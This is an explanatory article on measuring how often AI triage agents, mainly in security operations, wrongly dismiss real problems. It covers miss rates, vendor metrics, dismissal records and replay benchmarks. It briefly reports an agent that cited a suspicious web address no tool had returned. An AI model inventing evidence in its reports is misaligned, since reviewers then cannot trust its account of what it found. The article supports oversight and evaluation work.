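# Measuring the real problems that an AI agent wrongly dismisses

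## Why counts of closed items do not show missed problems

Triage means sorting incoming items into those that need attention and those that do not. Security teams triage alerts, online platforms triage posts that users report, lawyers triage documents before a trial, and hospitals triage scans. AI agents now do part of this work in all of these fields. An agent is a program, often built around a large language model, that looks up evidence about an item, reaches a verdict and acts on that verdict without waiting for a person.

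The Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft's Defender software is a typical case. According to Microsoft, the agent starts automatically when an alert of a supported type comes in, assigns the alert to itself and examines the evidence. If the agent judges the alert to be a false alarm, it labels the alert a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the activity to be malicious, the incident stays open for a human analyst. Most items are closed, since more than 90% of the suspicious emails that employees report in most organizations are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025) on Microsoft's blog.

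Usually, nothing more is recorded about an item after it is closed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack behind it can proceed undetected. The agents they tested missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack-related alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a language model that removed 90% of the false alarms it received, along with 31–44% of the attacks.

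### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

A real problem is an item that the agent should pass on for action, according to a definition set in advance. A dismissal is any decision or default that leaves an item without further attention. Each item is either a real problem or not, and the agent either passes it on or dismisses it, so there are four possible outcomes.

Take an invented queue that receives 100,000 items a month, 500 of them real problems. The agent passes on 10,000 items and dismisses 90,000.

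| | Real problem | Not a real problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes it on | 400 (true positives) | 9,600 (false positives, or false alarms) | 10,000 |
| Agent dismisses it | 100 (false negatives, or missed problems) | 89,900 (true negatives) | 90,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

In a real queue, most of this table is blank. The manager knows the totals on the right from the system's logs, and learns how the upper row splits once people have looked at the 10,000 items. Nobody looks at the 90,000, so the manager doesn't know the figure of 100 or the figure of 500, which depends on it.

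| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of all items that are real problems | 500 / 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Share of real problems that the agent dismissed | 100 / 500 | 20% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of real problems that the agent passed on | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Wrong-dismissal rate (false omission rate; "elusion" in legal review) | Share of dismissed items that were real problems | 100 / 90,000 | 0.11% |
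| Precision | Share of passed-on items that were real problems | 400 / 10,000 | 4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that were right | (400 + 89,900) / 100,000 | 90.3% |

The miss rate and the wrong-dismissal rate have the same numerator, the 100 missed problems, and people easily confuse them. The wrong-dismissal rate divides that number by all dismissals, while the miss rate divides it by all real problems. In the same month, the agent was right in 99.89% of its dismissals but missed one in five real problems.

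A short formula connects the two:

wrong-dismissal rate = miss rate × base rate ÷ share of items dismissed

In the example, the wrong-dismissal rate is 0.20 × 0.005 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11%. When real problems are rare, this rate stays low whatever the agent does. If the agent's 90,000 dismissals included all 500 real problems, the rate would still be only 0.56%, and its operator could report that more than 99.4% of dismissals were right. In many actual queues, real problems are even rarer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operations center where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If an agent dismissed 90% of alerts at that base rate, at least about 99.99% of its dismissals would be right, even if it dismissed every true attack.

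A low wrong-dismissal rate is desirable, and a reviewer can estimate the rate by sampling dismissed items, although very small rates take large samples to estimate precisely. To judge what share of the real problems the agent missed, the reviewer also needs the number of dismissals and an estimate of how many real problems the queue contained.

### The agent that dismisses everything

A script that closed every item on arrival would miss all 500 real problems, yet it would clear the backlog for good, take no measurable time per item and leave people nothing to do. Its accuracy would be 99.5%, because 99,500 of its 100,000 verdicts would be right. The working agent's accuracy is nine points lower because of its 9,600 false alarms.

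Accuracy fails to show missed problems because it gives them the same weight as false alarms, and there are far more chances to raise a false alarm. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of language models in security analysis, reports that GPT-5 reached 97.1% accuracy on a set of 35 alerts, five of which were real attacks. GPT-5 judged 34 alerts correctly, but the one it got wrong was a real attack, so its miss rate was 20%. Five attacks are too few to say much about the model, but the same proportions would give the same accuracy and miss rate in a larger set.

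The usual remedy is to report two rates side by side. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate security incidents, scores the share of real incidents that an agent detects and the share of harmless alerts that it correctly rejects. An agent that passes on everything gets 100% on detection and 0% on rejection; the script above gets the reverse. *SIR-Bench* then combines the two in an F-score, a weighted average that collapses to zero if either part is zero. Its weighting parameter, β, expresses how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With β set to 3, the standard formula becomes

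F₃ = 10 ÷ (9 ÷ detection rate + 1 ÷ rejection rate)

so that detection carries nine times the weight of rejection. The agent in the running example, with 80% detection and 90.4% rejection, scores 0.81. Experienced human analysts score about 0.86 by *SIR-Bench*'s estimate, from 85–90% detection and 70–80% rejection. The dismiss-everything script scores zero.

Detection gets the heavier weight because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, whereas a missed attack can leave an intruder inside the network to steal data or spread. For the same reason, Ndichu and colleagues reject accuracy as the goal for an alert filter. They recommend suppressing as many alerts as possible while keeping the miss rate within a fixed limit, which they say is typically under 2% in production systems. The miss rate of the agent in the example would be ten times that limit. But checking a filter against the limit,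 like calculating an F-score, requires the miss rate, which a live queue does not provide.

### What the usual metrics would show if misses doubled

A live queue supplies throughput metrics, which measure work done. According to Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022), the most common metrics in security operations centers are the number of issues closed and the mean time to close one. Agents are now measured this way too. The performance page for Microsoft's agent displays daily activity, mean time to triage and the computing capacity consumed. The dashboard that cristinadagamah describes for the phishing version adds the split between true and false positives over time, but that split records the agent's own verdicts unless an analyst has corrected them.

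Suppose next month's queue is identical, but the agent's miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The agent now dismisses 100 more real problems and treats every other item as before. To calculate the hours saved, assume a person would need ten minutes per item.

| Metric | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Items closed without a human | 90,000 | 90,100 |
| Share handled without a human | 90.0% | 90.1% |
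| Staff hours saved | 15,000 | 15,017 |
| Mean time to triage | unchanged | unchanged |
| Agent's verdicts, malicious to harmless | 10.0 to 90.0 | 9.9 to 90.1 |
| Real problems confirmed among items passed on | 400 | 300 |
| Precision | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Missed problems (which nobody sees) | 100 | 200 |

The first three metrics improve. Mean time to triage stays flat, but it would improve too if the agent were missing more problems because it gathered less evidence. Only the number of confirmed problems and the precision change noticeably, and a manager could easily misread both. The fall from 400 confirmed problems to 300 could be mistaken for a quiet month, and the fall in precision for a rise in false alarms. The natural response to false alarms is to tune the agent to escalate fewer items, which risks even more misses.

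Throughput metrics can also cause misses by changing how people work. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that staff have an incentive to close alerts quickly as false positives, instead of investigating them, when managers count tickets processed or the time taken to close one. Google Cloud similarly criticizes operations centers that fixate on the time taken to address an alert. Rapid7 describes analysts who were rewarded for fast triage and came to accept detection rules that produced easily dismissed false alarms, while rejecting rules that took longer to investigate even when these caught more real attacks. These reports concern people, but an engineer who used the same metrics to choose an agent's model, instructions or time limit would push the agent in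 the same direction.

Managers still need throughput metrics to plan staffing and notice a backlog, and Chismon accepts that they will track ticket numbers internally. But Chismon prefers to measure whether the center detects and responds to attacks in time. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* notes that this is hard to measure directly, because an attack that gets past an organization's other defenses should be very rare. Chismon therefore recommends simulated attacks.

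### Why complaints do not fill the gap

An analyst who spends ten minutes on a harmless alert can report the false alarm. Microsoft's agent accepts such corrections for email alerts and can learn from them. But when an agent wrongly dismisses a real problem, no analyst opens the alert, so nobody reports the error. If most corrections come from alerts that the agent passed to analysts, most will teach it to dismiss alerts.

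Content moderation has richer feedback than security, since other users can see a harmful post that stays up. That feedback is still lopsided, because a person whose post is removed knows at once and has a personal reason to object. According to the European Commission, EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions that restricted their own content or accounts since the Digital Services Act took effect. They appealed through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions.

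Complaints about content left up are fewer and harder to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about both removed content and potentially violating content that platforms left online. Courthouse News reports that the center reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to take down reported hate speech, and overturned 70% of the refusals. These are only cases that someone noticed, reported and then took to an outside body, presumably because the refusal looked wrong, so the 70% does not estimate how often platforms wrongly leave posts up. It does show that some wrong dismissals occur, which platforms' own statistics may not reveal. For example, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as accurate. That figure is a kind of precision, because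 it covers only content TikTok acted on and excludes posts its systems let through.

Some metrics even count an item as resolved when the user says nothing more. Fin is a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, and its headline metric is the share of conversations it resolves. An Intercom support engineer explained in *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?* that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer clicks to confirm that the answer helped or leaves without asking anything further. The resolution rate therefore includes customers who gave up and left with their problem unsolved.

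The denominator of such a rate can also change. When Fin stopped counting conversations that the agent had no chance to answer, its resolution rate went up, but the number of resolutions stayed the same. In a hypothetical case with 4,000 resolutions, cutting the number of conversations counted from 8,000 to 7,000 would raise the rate from 50% to 57%. Fin announced the change and gave a fair reason for it, but a customer comparing the months before and after would see an improvement that had not happened.

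### Finding the denominator: Rapid7's 99.93%

Published figures about triage products often leave the denominator unclear. Rapid7, a security company, includes an AI system for closing alerts in its monitoring services and software, and has advertised that system with the figure 99.93%. The figure is an accuracy in the title of Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*, but a "benign alert closure rate" in the body. In Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025), the triage "operates with 99.93% accuracy". In a June 2025 press release, Rapid7 (2025) wrote that the system "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". These phrases can be read in at least three ways.

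If the figure is a closure rate, the system closed 99.93% of all harmless alerts. The equivalent in the running example is 89,900 out of 99,500, or 90.4%. A closure rate measures saved work. It leaves out real attacks, so the script that dismisses everything would score 100%.

If the denominator is all the alerts that the system closed, 99.93% of closures were right and the wrong-dismissal rate is 0.07%. At that rate, the 90,000 dismissals in the example would include 63 missed problems. Whether 63 is a good result depends on how many real problems were in the queue, which Rapid7 does not report. The miss rate would be about 13% if the queue had 500 real problems and 90% if it had 70.

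The last possible interpretation is accuracy over all alerts. In the operations center where 0.01% of alerts were linked to real attacks, closing every alert would have been 99.99% accurate.

The 99.93% cannot be a percentage of the weekly alert volumes published with it. Rapid7 (2025) gave the figure alongside "nearly 5 trillion" weekly alerts in an April 2025 version of its announcement, and alongside more than 8 trillion in a May version. An error rate of 0.07% on 8 trillion alerts would mean 5.6 billion errors a week. Rapid7 also puts the labor saved at more than 200 analyst hours a week, but 200 hours would cover only 2,400 alerts at five minutes each. The percentage must describe a far smaller set of alerts, and none of the three announcements from May and June identifies that set or gives a count of malicious alerts or misses.

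The 99.93% figure alone is compatible with almost any miss rate, though the system may well be good. Rapid7 also says that the system documents every alert and leaves room for human intervention, which a customer would need to check it.

### Finding the denominator: Intezer's 1%

Intezer sells an AI system that investigates every alert, including the low-severity ones that many security teams ignore for lack of time. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, February 2026), written by Intezer's product marketing manager, summarizes an analysis of more than 25 million alerts. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as alerts labeled low-severity or informational. Schonberg estimates that an organization with about 450,000 alerts a year would therefore leave about 50 real threats uninvestigated. *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches* (Williams, 2026) reports both numbers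 correctly.

An article in The Hacker News that promotes Intezer's report applied the 1% to alerts, although that figure was a share of confirmed incidents. After giving the figure of 450,000 alerts, the article states that "One percent of that is roughly 54 real threats annually", but one percent of 450,000 is 4,500.

If the 54 threats are about 1% of confirmed incidents, the unreported total is about 5,400 a year, or a little over 1% of the organization's alerts. The 54 threats are then about 0.012% of all alerts, or one in 8,300.

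The 1% is a share of all real threats, so it is the miss rate of a policy that ignores every low-severity alert and properly investigates the rest. That policy would have a recall of about 99%, higher than that of any agent Tsegai and colleagues tested, although on different alerts. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against ignoring low-severity alerts than the marketing suggests, even if one uninvestigated threat a week is serious for the organization.

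The same confusion affects the figures for endpoints, meaning laptops, servers and other devices. Schonberg first says that nearly 2% of endpoint incidents began as low-severity alerts, which is a miss rate. Schonberg later says that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents, which is a wrong-dismissal rate. Both could be right only if there were about as many endpoint incidents as low-severity endpoint alerts, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake. Another pair of figures is consistent but gives different impressions because the percentages are of different totals. The Hacker News reports that security software had already marked 51% of 2,600 infected machines as cleaned up. Schonberg reports what must be the same 1,300 or so machines as 1.6% of the 82,000 that Intezer scanned.

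The 1% also depends on the accuracy of Intezer's own system, which triaged and investigated the alerts and passed fewer than 2% to a human analyst. The Hacker News gives the system's verdict accuracy as 98%. At that rate, 450,000 alerts a year would produce 9,000 wrong verdicts, more than the 5,400 incidents from which the 1% comes. The true share could be well above or well below 1%, depending on which alerts the system got wrong.

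## Deciding what counts as a missed problem and recording every dismissal

Before a team can measure its agent's miss rate, it has to define a real problem in writing and choose whether to count single alerts or whole incidents. It also has to trace every way an item can drop out of the queue, and record each dismissal in enough detail for a reviewer to judge it months later.

### A written definition of "real problem"

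In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from the security operations center of a US supercomputing facility by cause.

| Cause | Definition | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker compromised a system or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
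| Benign trigger | The detection rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | The researchers could not determine the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The base rate in this queue is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real problems, and 27%, some 3,500 times as high, if failed attempts count too. An agent that closed every alert about a failed attempt would have a very low miss rate under the narrow definition but a very high one under the broad definition.

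Other projects define a missed problem differently. *SIR-Bench* counts malicious activity that requires a response. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that predicts whether a human analyst would add an alert to an investigation, so repeating an analyst's mistake doesn't count as an error. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) sets a condition for each type of alert. For example, two logins need action if they are more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have traveled that far in the time between them. Reviewers can apply such a condition consistently, but it doesn't cover an attacker who logs in from the victim's own city.

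Without a written rule, even people who know the system well can disagree with an agent about the same evidence. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations center and built an agent that searches the center's logs and drafts a report with a verdict. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets. The agent's verdict matched the analyst's on 72, and one of the two was uncertain on 29. On the other seven, the agent drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

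Only one of the seven was a clear error by the agent. A computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address, which some malware also does. The alert included a link to a sample of such malware as background reading, and the agent reported the sample as though it were on the computer. The other six were judgment calls. Five of them depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a match with a detection rule, and in four of those five the firewall had already blocked the traffic. A written rule to take no action on blocked traffic would have settled all four.

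These seven disputes concern possible false alarms, but the same questions come up when a reviewer checks dismissed items. A reviewer who found seven such disputes among the dismissals could report one missed problem or seven. The study provides little evidence about how often the agent misses attacks. The analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts, but they had chosen which tickets to give it and could see its draft.

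The definition of a missed problem should also account for local knowledge. The agent was undecided on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about network tunnels, which students at the university often set up for ordinary reasons. The analysts knew this, but the agent couldn't have learned it from any of its tools.

For the running example, a workable definition might be: "An alert is a real problem if it arose from unauthorized activity that gained access to an account, a machine or data. Blocked attempts and authorized tests do not count. The reviewer judges by everything known at the time of the review." Because the reviewer may know more than the agent did, a dismissal can be a miss even if it was reasonable given the evidence the agent had. The team also needs a label for items that nobody can resolve. Wei and colleagues use "Undetermined"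 for alerts with insufficient evidence, but they group it with the verdicts that need no action, so an unresolved alert counts as dismissed.

### Counting alerts or incidents

One attack often raises several alerts. Over six months, Sophos analysts grouped 161,886 alerts into 30,194 investigations, an average of about five each. If the agent sends an analyst any one of an attack's alerts, the analyst has a chance to find the rest.

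Suppose an attack raises three alerts and the agent has a 20% chance of dismissing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that the agent dismisses all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If whatever misleads the agent on one alert also misleads it on the other two, the agent dismisses either all three or none, and the chance that it dismisses all three is 20%.

Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose that in one attack out of ten, the agent dismisses all three alerts because a log it needs is offline. In the other nine, it dismisses each alert independently with a probability of 11.1%, so the miss rate per alert is still 20%. The agent then misses 10.1% of attacks, nearly all because of the offline log. Independence is a poor assumption when one model judges all the alerts with the same prompt and tools.

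Canale counted both alerts and attacks in a simulated network. In one set-up, Google's Gemini 4 closed 21 of 59 attack alerts (36%), which left 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%) with no open alert. The two rates were close because each attack raised few alerts. In another set-up, an earlier stage spread the evidence of each attack across linked accounts and machines, which raised more alerts, and a fixed rule sent the riskiest ones straight to analysts. Gemini 4 then closed 109 attack alerts without missing any attacks. Turcotte and colleagues found similar overlap between alerts at Sophos, where the events behind the system's missed alerts had raised other alerts in all but two cases over six months.

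One noisy attack can also dominate the alert counts. The 1,114 true-attack alerts that Yang and colleagues found came from just three attacks, which raised 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. An agent that escalated the 1,101 and dismissed the other 13 would have a miss rate of 1.2% per alert, yet it would have missed two of the three attacks. If it instead dismissed 1,100 alerts from the noisy attack and escalated the rest, its miss rate per alert would be 98.7%, but it would have missed no attacks.

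A team that counts incidents should also set a deadline, so that an attack counts as caught only if the agent passes on an alert soon enough to be useful. The noisy attack triggered its first alert at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognized it at 7:11. By then the attacker had used the compromised server to scan other networks and guess passwords.

The 500 real problems in the running example are alerts. If they came from 100 attacks with five alerts each, the 100 missed alerts could be every alert from 20 attacks, or one alert from each of the 100 attacks, in which case no attack went unseen. A reviewer has to link dismissed alerts to attacks to know which happened, and nobody does that at the time of dismissal. Yang and colleagues did it afterwards by matching network addresses and dates. Other fields also have to choose what to count, because many users may report one post and one patient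 may have several scans.

### Six ways to dismiss an item

An agent's explicit verdicts are the easiest dismissals to find. Items also disappear in ways that nobody thinks of as a decision.

| How the item is dismissed | Record it typically leaves |
|---|---|
| The agent closes it with a reason | A verdict and an explanation |
| The system merges it as a duplicate | The surviving item, often without the details of the merged one |
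| The agent ranks it so low that nobody reads it | A score, but no verdict |
| A filter removes it before the agent sees it | Nothing in the queue, only the filter's settings |
| The agent leaves it out of a summary | A summary with no sign of the omission |
| The agent abandons it when a tool fails | An error in the agent's log |

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes a typical design. The software company's agent adds a note to each alert with its classification, confidence, rationale and details of the run. Customers can let the agent close alerts that it classifies as false positives above a chosen confidence level.

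The monitoring tool at the supercomputing facility combined scanning alerts from the same attacker into one summary and dropped the list of machines scanned. Only 52% of the alerts still identified a victim. The researchers recovered many of the missing addresses from connection logs, which raised the number of known victim addresses from 18,115 to 69,356, but the facility deletes those logs after two years.

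An agent can miss a real problem without judging it harmless, by ranking it too low to be reviewed. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model's ranking on 1.59 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups. An analyst who followed the ranking and had time to review a quarter of the groups would have seen only 6.0% of those linked to attacks. Sorting by the number of alerts in each group would have caught 42.4%, and a random order about 25%. The model had little information beyond alert types and rough counts, so a better-informed ranking might do much better.

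When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts for matching activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The version history records each exclusion but not the activity it hides.

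Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details. If a system marks all of a summary's source alerts as handled, the alerts that the summary omitted look the same as those it covered.

**Abandoned.** The university's system stops a run that exceeds its time limit and reports it as failed. On 12 tickets the agent's tools returned nothing, and the analyst filled in the missing details about the device, user or traffic by hand. An agent working alone has no analyst to do this, and if it closes items by default after an error, the error becomes a dismissal. An agent that searches live logs, like those Tsegai and colleagues tested, might also treat an empty result as evidence that nothing happened.

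Comparing totals can reveal dismissals that were never recorded. The number of items received should equal the number passed on plus the number of recorded dismissals. If the log in the running example held only 82,000 dismissals, 8,000 items must have left the queue without being passed on or recorded as dismissed.

### What to store with each dismissal

The table shows a record for an invented alert about an unusual login.

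| What to store | Example | Use in a later review |
|---|---|---|
| The item as received | First login from Lisbon, 2:14 a.m. | Shows what the agent had to judge, even if the source has since changed |
| The evidence retrieved | Full calendar entry and login history | Lets the reviewer check the agent's reasoning |
| Searches that failed or came back empty | Device log timed out; malware search found nothing | Separates "found nothing" from "could not look" |
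| The stated reason | "The user is traveling" | Gives the reviewer a claim to test |
| Versions and settings | Model, prompt and closing threshold | Shows which misses came from which configuration |
| Type of dismissal and links | Closed with a reason; account, device, address | Lets the reviewer group alerts into incidents |

The evidence must include the tools' raw responses, because an agent's account of them can be wrong. In one university ticket, the agent reported a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from. A reviewer with the raw responses could have searched them for the address.

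Teams need a record of each dismissal because running the agent again may not reproduce it. Canale found that Gemini 4 could give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. The agent may also have changed since the dismissal. At the university, analysts could switch between three models, and they used prompts they had written themselves for 55 of the 108 tickets. Unless a team records the model and prompt versions, it cannot tell whether a rise in misses came from a new prompt or a new kind of attack.

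Text records take up little space. The agents in *CORTEX* process about 23,600 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 94 kilobytes of text, per alert. At that size, the 90,000 dismissals in the running example would fill about 8.5 gigabytes a month. Privacy may be a bigger constraint, since the records can contain names, locations and messages. The team therefore needs to limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

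Items that the agent never opened need a shorter record. For a merged item, the team can store the original and a link to the item it was merged into. For a low-ranked item, the team needs to store the score and the cutoff that applied that day.

### Problems that never reach the queue

Even complete records cover only the items that entered the queue. Of the 11 true attacks on the supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, and all four involved compromised accounts. Account holders discovered two of these attacks, and other tools or parties found the other two.

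Canale's simulation shows how large this gap can be. Of 73 attacks, 34 never produced an alert for the model to judge. In the set-up where Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed 12 of the remaining 39, its miss rate was 31%, but analysts never saw 46 of the 73 attacks, or 63%. Even a perfect review of everything Gemini 4 dismissed would find only those 12, though a search of the raw logs might find some of the other 34.

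## Replaying past cases whose answers are known

Before a team lets an agent close anything, it can run the agent on past items whose right answers it already knows. The agent judges each item as if it had just arrived, and the team calculates the miss rate, which is the share of real problems the agent dismisses. The reliability of that rate depends on the quality of the old answers and on how closely the team can recreate what the agent would have seen at the time.

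### How to run a replay

The cases should be newer than anything that shaped the agent, including the examples in its prompt and any cases that engineers consulted while rewriting its instructions. Canale ran such a check on the set-up in which Gemini 4 closed 109 attack alerts without missing an attack. In the original simulated networks, detection of 25 attacks had depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it missed none of them. Canale then froze the design and generated three new networks, where Gemini 4 missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. With so few attacks, chance could explain part of the difference.

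The team should replay every real problem it has on file, but it needs only a sample of the harmless items. The miss rate depends only on the real problems, and the sample is enough to estimate how often the agent raises false alarms. The wrong-dismissal rate, which is the share of dismissals that are wrong, also depends on how common real problems are, so the team has to calculate it with the live queue's base rate.

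Next, the team hides the old verdicts by removing closure reasons, tags and links to incident reports from the item and from every tool the agent can search.

The agent should also see the evidence as it stood on the day of the case. An antivirus service may not recognize a new malicious file during an attack but list it as malware a month later, so an agent that looks up the file today has help that a live agent would have lacked. Filtering search results by date is a weak safeguard. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for material on 393 forecasting questions, with a filter meant to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer, often because someone had updated an old page or because a sidebar linked to recent news. On a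 subset of these questions, a model's Brier score (its mean squared error, where lower is better) was 0.24 without the leaks, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50%" every time, and 0.11 with them.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of the evidence. The tool responses stored with each dismissal can serve this purpose, but they cover only the searches that the original agent made. A new version of the agent may search for something else. If the organization has since deleted the relevant logs, that search returns nothing and the replay may overstate the miss rate.

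Some models answer the same input differently each time, so the team should run each case several times. Dismissing a real problem in all five runs suggests that the agent has a lasting weakness, while dismissing it in only one may be due to chance. Repeated runs don't add cases, so ten runs on 200 real problems still provide evidence about only 200 problems.

When Elastic tests models for security work, it counts errors and timeouts separately and leaves them out of the quality score. That makes sense for comparing models, but if the live system would close an item after a crash, a replay should count the crash as a dismissal.

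Finally, the team reports the miss rate for each type of problem, with an interval. Suppose the team in the running example replays 200 confirmed problems from earlier months:

| Type of problem | Replayed | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 120 | 12 | 10% | 6–17% |
| Stolen account | 60 | 18 | 30% | 20–43% |
| Misuse by an insider | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% |
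| All | 200 | 40 | 20% | 15–26% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work well for small counts. With n real problems, a miss rate of p and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The overall rate applies only to this mix of problems. If phishing made up 40% of the real problems in the live queue, stolen accounts 40% and insiders 20%, the same agent would miss 26% of them (0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%).

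### ALERT-BENCH: five agents that missed 40% to 70% of attack alerts

ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, tests security agents by replaying a public recording of four days of activity on an enterprise network during a staged attack. The researchers fed the logs in their original order into Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, which raised alerts as it would have live. They sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The labels come from annotations of the attack's own events, so they don't depend on what an analyst noticed.

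An agent starts with one alert and decides which logs to search before escalating or dismissing the alert. The researchers compared five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

| Design | How the agent works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then gives a verdict | 3 | 91 | 40.4% |
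| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 5 | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 | 70.2% |

The simplest design did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack alerts.

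Direct-Prompt raised only one false alarm. It dismissed 1,112 alerts, and 1,021 of those dismissals (91.8%) were right. Anyone who checked only that percentage could have thought it a fairly good agent, although a script that dismissed every alert would have been right 82% of the time. At the running example's base rate of 0.5%, an agent with Direct-Prompt's error rates would be right in 99.8% of its dismissals and would still miss 40% of the real problems.

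The agents often missed different alerts, and only 26 of the 225 were missed by all five. Sending analysts every alert that any of the five escalated would have cut the miss rate to 11.6%, but analysts would have received 342 alerts instead of Direct-Prompt's 135, and the organization would have paid for five agents.

### What the agents did before dismissing an attack

The researchers recorded every search and result, which let them compare the investigations that ended in a miss with those that didn't.

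Empty searches were the clearest warning sign. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, against 30.3% when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour, but none of the five designs included a check on whether the agent had searched enough. Across all five, 211 of the 602 misses followed an investigation that found no records.

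This habit is hard to notice in a live queue because it usually leads to the right answer. Of the dismissals made without any records, 937 (82%) were correct. The pattern also doesn't prove that the empty searches caused the misses, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder to recognize anyway. A team can still use the pattern to find dismissals made without evidence if its logs separate empty searches from failed ones.

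Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 16 from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. Most of those 79 were harmless alerts that it now escalated, so the number of missed attacks rose by only six. It retrieved no new record in 74 of the 95 reversals, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

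The agents also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one (0.86 to 1.25 times as many), even though people might never look at a dismissed alert again. In four of the five designs, fewer of the searches before a dismissal found anything.

### A redesigned agent that missed 3.1%

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among several agents. A Strategist investigates and proposes a verdict. An Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, challenges the proposal. A Judge then decides or asks for more evidence. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or the investigation is complete enough.

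On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, with an interval of 1.5% to 6.3%. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Analysts would have received 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), compared with 135 (10.8%) from Direct-Prompt. The extra load was worthwhile because 84 of the 95 additional alerts were attacks. AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert and Direct-Prompt about $0.016. For the running example's 100,000 items, that would be roughly $10,900 and $1,600 a month.

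The debate between agents does not explain the lower miss rate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four of the 54 attack alerts. Adding the other agents reduced false alarms from five to one, but the full system used more than five times as much text. On the full set, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated.

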